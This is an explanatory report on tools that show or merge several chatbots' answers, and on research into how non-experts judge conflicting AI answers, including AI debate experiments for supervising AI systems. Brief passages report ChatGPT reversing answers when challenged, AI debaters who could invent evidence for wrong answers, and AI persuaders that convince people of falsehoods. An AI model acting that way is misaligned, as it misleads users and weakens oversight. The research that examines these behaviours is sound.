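Perplexity promised "a more accurate, higher‑confidence answer" in its launch post for Model Council. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026), which reproduces the post, warns that when several models agree, their answer can look more reliable than it is. Higher confidence helps users only if the answer is also more likely to be right.

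Microsoft has a similar mode, also called Model Council, in Researcher, a Copilot tool that writes research reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report. A judge model then summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. According to Microsoft, users need a Copilot license and a place in Frontier, its early-access program.

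Researcher's default mode is Critique, not Model Council. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it before the user sees it. If the reviewer corrects a fact in the draft, the user gets the corrected version but doesn't learn that the models disagreed.

The blog post gives test results for Critique but none for Model Council. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, with an AI model as the grader, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

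### How a summary can lose a conflict

Perplexity's synthesizer lists the differences between the models' answers. According to the technology site CIOL, it also resolves conflicts where possible and writes a single answer. This improves the answer if the synthesizer usually resolves conflicts correctly, but the user misses a warning of uncertainty whenever it resolves one without telling her.

The worked example with correlated errors shows how much this matters. One of the two models is right in 120 of their 156 disagreements. Suppose a synthesizer chooses the right answer on 70% of the 120:

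| What the user sees | Wrong answers | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer, with a note when B disagrees | 150 | 96 | 54 |
| A merged answer that doesn't mention conflicts | 126 | 0 | 126 |
| A merged answer with conflicts marked | 126 | 72 | 54 |

A user who ignores warnings does better with either merged answer than with A's. But a user who looks up the right answer after every warning has 54 errors if the tool shows conflicts and 126 if it doesn't. Even a synthesizer that always chose the right answer when one of the models had it would leave her with 90 errors, without warning her of any.

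But marking the conflicts would also flag 84 right answers, and she might reject some of those, as people did in the experiments with second opinions.

Developers' instructions to the synthesizer partly determine whether a conflict between models appears in the combined answer. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) reprints a prompt from an earlier method for combining several models' answers. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, and a request for a single refined reply. A model can follow these instructions by choosing one side of a conflict without mentioning the other.

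A medical study used a more elaborate process with the same effect. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models answer a question, then review and rank the anonymized answers. One model then uses the answers and rankings to write a final answer. To prevent bias in the grading, the researchers gave it the same format as a single model's answer, so a doctor who received such an answer couldn't tell whether the four models had agreed or split evenly.

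Other tools favor the majority by design. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes a mobile app that flags disagreements among three models but accepts only information that a consensus supports. This rule would filter out a claim that one model had invented, but also C's correction about the Isa allowance, because neither of the other models mentioned it.

New Atlas' *Put ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini side by side for a one-time $54.97*, an advertisement for another comparison tool, encourages users to apply a similar rule themselves. It suggests that if three models agree and a fourth doesn't, the fourth response is the one to check. The majority is often more likely to be right, but in the Colombian law test, sometimes only a small minority of the models answered correctly, so a lone dissenting answer is a reason to check the majority's answer too.

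A model that combines other models' answers can also drop a minority point even when no rule tells it to. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) tested two ways of combining three models' answers to research questions. In direct fusion, a model combines the answers in one step. In the council, an analyst first lists the claims, agreements and conflicts, and then a model writes the final answer.

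The researchers looked at points that a good answer should include but that only one of the three models had covered. The council's final answers covered 51.1% of these points, and direct fusion covered 43.7%. Listing the conflicts first seems to have helped, but the council still missed about half of the points. On a subset of 68 tasks, its answers scored 1.69 points lower overall than direct fusion's. Many of the missing points may have been useful additions rather than dissenting answers, so these figures don't measure how often a synthesizer hides a contradiction.

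The same paper warns that claims may seem compatible but refer to different periods, populations or definitions. In the travel insurance example, a synthesizer could blend the American and British rules into "between 60 days and five years", which is not the rule in either country. Someone who saw the original answers would at least know that something was wrong.

### A tool that aligns the answers

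Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *LLMartini*, a tool that merges what models agree on and highlights the rest. They first surveyed 383 people, with an average age of 24, and found that 93% used two or more models. They then had 19 people use a simple prototype with four chatbots for a week and designed LLMartini around what those people did and wanted.

LLMartini handles a request as follows:

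1. A model classifies the request. By default, the tool sends requests to generate content to all four chatbots and other requests to two.
2. If the user asks to combine the answers, a model judges how different they are. When they differ too much, the tool recommends a side-by-side view in which the answers scroll together.
3. Otherwise, the model splits each answer into short units of meaning and looks for matching units in the other answers.
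4. The tool merges units with similar meanings and leaves them unhighlighted. If only one chatbot provided a unit, the tool highlights it in that chatbot's color.
5. If two units cover the same point but differ in meaning, the tool keeps both. The user switches between them with arrows that appear when she moves the pointer over the text.
6. A further step smooths the wording and checks the division into units.

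If the tool combines two contradictory answers, it will probably show one of the conflicting claims and hide the other behind the arrows in step 5. The user might never look for the hidden claim, and it would also be missing from any text she copies, because the tool copies only what is visible. The arrows work well for choosing between two phrasings of a sentence, but they are a poor way to warn someone that a fact is in dispute.

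Unhighlighted text can also mislead non-experts. Shi and colleagues left merged text unhighlighted partly to indicate that it was reliable, and some users treated it as a "quality filter". That is reasonable as a rough guide, but any error the chatbots share will appear in the text that looks most trustworthy.

To test LLMartini, Shi and colleagues recruited 18 new people with an average age of 25 and varied experience of chatbots. Each completed 12 tasks with LLMartini and 12 by switching between browser tabs or apps and combining the answers by hand. The tasks included writing, editing, finding information and solving problems. These are the average results:

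| Measure | LLMartini | Switching tabs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, excluding waiting for models | 2.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 41 | 60 |
| Usability score (0–100) | 76 | 50 |
| Willingness to use it (7-point scale) | 6.2 | 4.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant, so LLMartini made the work faster and easier. But Shi and colleagues didn't measure whether people ended up with correct answers. A task ended when the participant had a combined result they found acceptable, so someone who quickly accepted a wrong answer would have improved the average time. The paper later mentions a better error rate but gives no figures.

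The experiment also can't show whether several answers are better than one, because people consulted several models in both conditions.

Participants with less experience of chatbots especially liked the automatic merging. One said it saved them from having to compare answers and choose between them. These participants may also have the greatest need to see when answers conflict, since they know less about how chatbots go wrong. Other participants noticed that the tool sometimes dropped details when it merged long answers, and some had to go back to the originals.

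Shi and colleagues suggest that one model may be enough for factual questions, because users in the first study felt that chatbots' answers to these varied little. But for someone worried about errors, factual questions are where a second model is most useful as a warning. LLMartini uses two chatbots for these questions by default, but it ranks chatbots by how often the 19 people in the first study liked their answers, not by accuracy.

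### Highlighting similar text across many answers

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) studied people who compared many answers at once, up to 100 in one case. Their interface could highlight exact matches between answers or words that were unusual in one of them. It could also group sentences that shared many words and appeared at a similar point in their answers.

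The interface had two ways of showing these groups, and one could hide a contradiction that the other could make easier to see. "The Isa allowance is £20,000" and "The Isa allowance is £25,000" differ only in the figure, so the software would probably group them. In the grid view, both sentences would have the same color. One participant stopped reading sentences in full after seeing a similar one highlighted, and someone who did that here could miss the conflict. The interleaved view puts one sentence under the other and grays out words that repeat the line above, so the second figure would stand out.

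Gero and colleagues didn't test this, because their tasks had no right answers. The participants were 24 graduate students, most of whom had some experience with language models. They used the new interface for some tasks and a plain list of answers for others.

In the first task, participants chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the email. Some liked having all nine versions in view, but one said it was "too much information".

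In the second task, participants looked at 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 to a request for study advice, such as how to prepare for an exam, and had up to ten minutes to list differences between the two models. They found significantly more differences with the new interface and felt more successful, but didn't report a lower mental workload. They also spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes versus 8.8), which may explain part of the improvement, because people who spent more time tended to find more differences.

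Highlighting therefore seems to help people notice differences when there is too much text to read. A non-expert with answers from three chatbots is closer to the students with nine emails, for whom highlighting had no measurable benefit. The students also got credit for any difference between the models, including differences in style. A user who wants a warning needs to find the few differences that matter.

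In a separate set of case studies, one person asked a model how two trademarks might be confused, and used the colored groups to compare sentences that were almost the same except for their adjectives. She knew that a different adjective could change the outcome of a trademark dispute. A non-expert could see the same adjectives and not realize that the difference was important.

### Help or confusion?

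The best argument for these tools is that they reveal contradictions a user would otherwise never see. Someone who asks only model A about her Isa gets no sign that anything is wrong. If a tool also shows her model C's correction, she has a specific claim to check. Contradictions can also change what people do. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, one participant trusted ChatGPT less after noticing inconsistencies and submitted a different answer from the one it gave.

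These tools can help only if the user turns them on. LeBigData describes Perplexity's Model Council as slower than an ordinary search and unsuited to quick everyday questions, and Clearafi's basic plan includes only 120 comparisons a year. Users will probably save these tools for questions they already have doubts about. They would then be most likely to miss a contradiction between the models' answers when the first answer seems obviously right.

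It is also unclear what a non-expert should do when she sees a contradiction. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) present an interface that shows inconsistencies between one model's answers to the same question. They suggest that users could disregard inconsistent content because it is unlikely to be true. But in the experiments with conflicting passages, split panels and second opinions, people who became more willing to reject AI answers usually rejected correct ones too.

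The main argument against the tools is that they give people more to read and more to decide. The number of answers matters, since three passages helped comprehension less than two did in the Nobel Prize experiment, and 3–2 splits among advisers eliminated the gains in accuracy. Several people in the case studies by Gero and colleagues were reluctant to look at many answers at once, generally because they expected to be overwhelmed. They changed their minds when they tried it, but they were using the tool for their own projects and had a researcher to help them.

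A more demanding interface can make people more skeptical without making them act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks a model's answer to a scholarly question into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, but several made few changes to the model's text. The researchers suspect that learning the interface distracted participants from the writing task. A tool that compares several models might have the same problem, especially for occasional users.

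People may also choose between answers for the wrong reasons. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students rated three ChatGPT answers to each question. They rated the language as highly as that of the sample solutions, and students who knew less physics were more susceptible to incorrect explanations. In the first LLMartini study, people were more inclined to adopt an answer with something unexpected in it, because it made the model seem more thorough and reliable. A side-by-side view could therefore lead someone to abandon a plain, correct answer for a wrong one that includes a surprising detail.

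None of this shows whether the tools do more good than harm, and the claim that they help non-experts get more right answers is untested. Shi and colleagues and Gero and colleagues compared layouts but didn't check whether people made correct decisions. In the studies of synthesizers, researchers graded the final text, not what readers did with it.

A useful trial would give non-experts questions with known answers and randomly assign each person to see one model's answer, several side by side, several with differences highlighted, or a summary. Participants could look things up, and researchers would count separately how often they rejected wrong answers and right ones. Some questions should be ones that all the models get wrong in the same way, to test whether seeing the models agree makes people less likely to check.

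## How can a non-expert tell which conflicting answer is right?

Suppose a parent asks two chatbots how much of a liquid medicine to give her child, and one answers 10 ml and the other 5 ml. She knows that at least one is wrong, but rereading the answers will rarely tell her which, because she can't judge their medical claims. She usually does better to look for outside evidence, such as the leaflet in the box, or to choose an option that does little harm whichever answer is right.

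### Choosing between experts

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls it the novice/2-expert problem: someone with no confident opinion of her own hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which one to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
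- assessments of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth she can't determine herself. For most parents, "Young children clear this drug slowly" is esoteric, while "The label lists a dose for each age" is exoteric, meaning they can check it. If a novice can't judge the arguments directly, she might notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttal in return. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

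Chatbots make both signs less useful because they reply quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. Some people in the Nobel Prize experiment chose the more fluent passage. The parent may learn little from pasting each chatbot's answer into the other to see which one backs down, since ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer simply because a user challenged it.

The parent could also ask a third chatbot to break the tie. Goldman warns against relying on the number of experts on each side when some merely repeat others, as a guru's followers do. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Chatbots usually meet this condition to some degree, even when their errors are correlated. But if the third chatbot is a near-copy of one of the first two, it will give the same answer as that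 one whether or not it is right, so its answer won't help the parent choose between them.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that choosing an answer by how many experts support it is often a bad idea, but he objects that Goldman's argument relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general.

Benchmark scores are the closest thing a chatbot has to credentials. They can help if the gap is large, as in the earlier example of two models that were right 90% and 70% of the time. But leading models often have similar scores, and an average over many subjects is weak evidence of how accurate a model is about children's medicines.

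A source's interests can be easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user could likewise be wary of a chatbot that recommends its own maker's product. Checking for interests doesn't help the parent, since neither company gains from a larger or smaller dose.

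Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check a prediction of an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside on the day can see whether it was right. If someone's predictions like this keep coming true, the novice can infer that this person knows something she doesn't.

A user could keep a similar tally for two chatbots, but it would take a while to become informative, and one of the companies may have replaced its model by then. In the section on second opinions, the better of the two AIs was right in 63% of their disagreements. After ten disagreements whose correct answers the user later learned, that AI would be ahead 71% of the time, level 17% and behind 12%.

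Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes justify trusting one expert over another, but that their position is often daunting. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more pessimistic reply to Goldman, casts doubt on whether novices facing conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgment.

### When each answer comes with reasons

If people can use arguments to choose between answers, seeing the reasons on both sides should make them more accurate. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* with 178 people who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same AI's verdicts, 8 of which were wrong. One group saw only those verdicts, a second also saw highlighted words that supported them, and a third saw all of this plus a second AI's opposite verdicts and the words that supported those.

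People who saw the dissenting explanation followed the first AI's wrong verdicts significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one, but their accuracy wasn't significantly different. If accuracy was exactly the same, they must also have rejected more right verdicts. With 8 wrong verdicts and 12 right ones, a 15-percentage-point fall in how often people accepted wrong verdicts would be cancelled out by a 10-point rise in how often they rejected right ones.

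The second AI contradicted the first on all 20 reviews, so the contradiction couldn't show which verdicts were wrong. Only the highlighted words could, and they don't seem to have helped. A separate group that judged the reviews without AI was right 61% of the time, about the same as every group with AI help. People who saw dissenting explanations also agreed with the first AI's verdicts about as often as this group, which never saw them, so the dissent seems to have led people to rely on their own judgment.

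Another group saw evidence for and against the verdict, all of it from the first AI. They over-relied on that AI significantly more than people who saw a second AI disagree. This suggests that people respond to disagreement from a separate source, not just to counterarguments. But Reingold and colleagues tested only one task, and the explanations were highlighted words, which couldn't prove an answer right.

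Reasons may help more when they counter a user's current bias. *Adjust for Trust* also tested the trust-dependent arguments described earlier, using a simulated AI that advised laypeople on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. Each participant answered 30 questions, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When trust was above 8, reasons against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. When trust was below 5, reasons for it reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%. Giving either kind of reason on every question helped less, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate.

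Making people wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even though the pause gave them no new reasons. Part of the benefit of counterarguments may come from slowing people down. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which chatbot users rarely do. Participants also had to tell the software how much they trusted it. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behavior but couldn't do so accurately.

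### Judging a debate between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a judge who doesn't know the answer picks a winner. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that they couldn't read but the debaters could. Judges were right 84% of the time with debates between humans, compared with 74% with human consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer. Debates between AIs brought no gain over AI consultancy, partly because the AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence.

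Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Unlike ordinary users, these judges had been trained and selected by a test, and software showed them which quotations matched the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it.

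Later experiments used questions closer to those people ask chatbots. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were skeptics. The AIs could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no source text that the judges lacked. The debaters argued about little-known developments in science and technology, in short turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged just one exchange. Here is how often judges were right in the four experiments with AI debaters:

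| Experiment | After consultancy | After debate | Evidence available to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 80% | 78% | Quotations from a hidden story |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | Verified quotations from a hidden story |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% | Arguments with cited sources, answers to questions |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% | 58% | Arguments only |

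The last result is the most relevant to someone who has only two chatbots' arguments, and it is the least encouraging. Accuracy rose significantly during the debate, from 41% to 58%, but it started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing after the debate would have been enough to raise accuracy to 50%. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that 58% was better than guessing.

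Consultancy is also easier to beat than a good chatbot, because the consultant is wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, people's final answers were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. By this calculation, debate does better only when the single adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

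When two chatbots conflict, either one is often wrong. In the worked example, model A was right in only 38–46% of its disagreements with model B. A user who knows that the answers conflict may therefore gain more from hearing both sides than one who doesn't know.

A judge's confidence gives some guidance about when to trust the outcome. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. The parent could keep looking when the arguments leave her unsure, but even when she feels confident, 74% accuracy is not good enough for a medicine dose.

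### Can the wrong answer be more persuasive?

The main objection to letting non-experts judge AI arguments is that the more persuasive side may win even if it is wrong. Supporters of debate reply that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it.

Some evidence favors the supporters. When Khan and colleagues selected AI debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, and the AI judge became more accurate. Selecting a lone consultant's arguments the same way made the judge less accurate, so the benefit seems to depend on having an opponent. The verified quotations probably helped too.

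In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream beliefs gave up about 13% of their initially right answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy, in which a consultant argued without an opponent. Skeptics showed no significant difference between the two formats. A consultant that contradicted a judge's first answer was more likely to change it when the consultant was right (75% of the time) than when it was wrong (51%).

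In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, the chatbot persuaded people who had little confidence equally well whether it was right or wrong, though confident people resisted some of its falsehoods. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, so the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. A non-expert who has just seen two chatbots conflict is likely to have little confidence too, though she can at least read an opposing argument.

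Carro and colleagues studied AI judges that discussed a debate in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). The pattern reversed in groups of different models (11.1% for right answers and 27.8% for wrong ones). These results may reflect how firmly the judges held the beliefs the researchers had given them rather than how persuasive the wrong arguments were, and they may not apply to people.

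### What a warned user can do

The parent should first check that the two answers really conflict. Both could be right if they are based on different strengths of the liquid or different ages. If she gives both chatbots her child's age and weight and the exact product name, the conflict may disappear.

If it doesn't, checking a source is usually the best next step. She can ask the chatbots where the dose is printed instead of asking each one to argue for its answer. Then she only has to read the leaflet, not understand how the drug works.

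A check can still fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes people who decide whether to accept a model's answer, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For example, a leaflet for a different strength of the medicine could seem to confirm the wrong dose, or the parent could read the wrong row of the table.

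Even an imperfect check helps a lot. Suppose the first chatbot is right in 38 of 100 conflicts, as in the worked example with correlated errors. If the user's checks confirm 10% of its wrong answers and reject 5% of its right ones, she will confirm about 36 right answers and 6 wrong ones. An answer that passes the check is right about 85% of the time, up from 38% without the check.

She could also ask a pharmacist, who has relevant credentials and can ask about things she didn't think to mention, such as other medicines the child is taking. Friends who know no more than she does are less useful. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several non-experts who had read a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and discussing the debate with each other didn't make people more accurate.

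Postponing the decision makes sense if better information is coming and waiting does little harm. The pharmacy may open in the morning, just as the eclipse eventually shows whether the astronomer's prediction was right. Waiting doesn't help if she will only reread the same two answers.

If she has to act, she can compare what each mistake would cost. Suppose she puts the harm of giving 10 ml when 5 ml is right at 100, and the harm of giving 5 ml when 10 ml is right at 5. She thinks there is a 60% chance that 10 ml is right and a 40% chance that 5 ml is. The costs here are invented, and the table assumes that the pharmacist gives her the right dose:

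| Option | Cost if 10 ml is right | Cost if 5 ml is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 ml | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Give 5 ml | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait and ask a pharmacist in the morning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Phone a pharmacist now | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Phoning is the best option. If she can't reach anyone, 5 ml is far better than 10 ml, even though she thinks 10 ml is more likely to be right. Giving 10 ml would make sense only if she were over 95% sure it was right. So she can sometimes make a reasonable choice without working out which chatbot is right.

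But both chatbots may be wrong. In the worked example with correlated errors, both models were wrong in 23% of the disagreements. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the right dose is only 2 ml, and that giving 5 ml would then cause a harm of 60. If the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected harm of giving 5 ml rises from 3 to 8.7, and waiting until morning becomes better.

The smaller dose isn't always the safer choice. With a medicine that prevents seizures, giving too little could be more dangerous than giving too much. To choose the option that does the least harm if it is wrong, the parent has to know which mistake is worse, and she may need the pharmacist to tell her that too.
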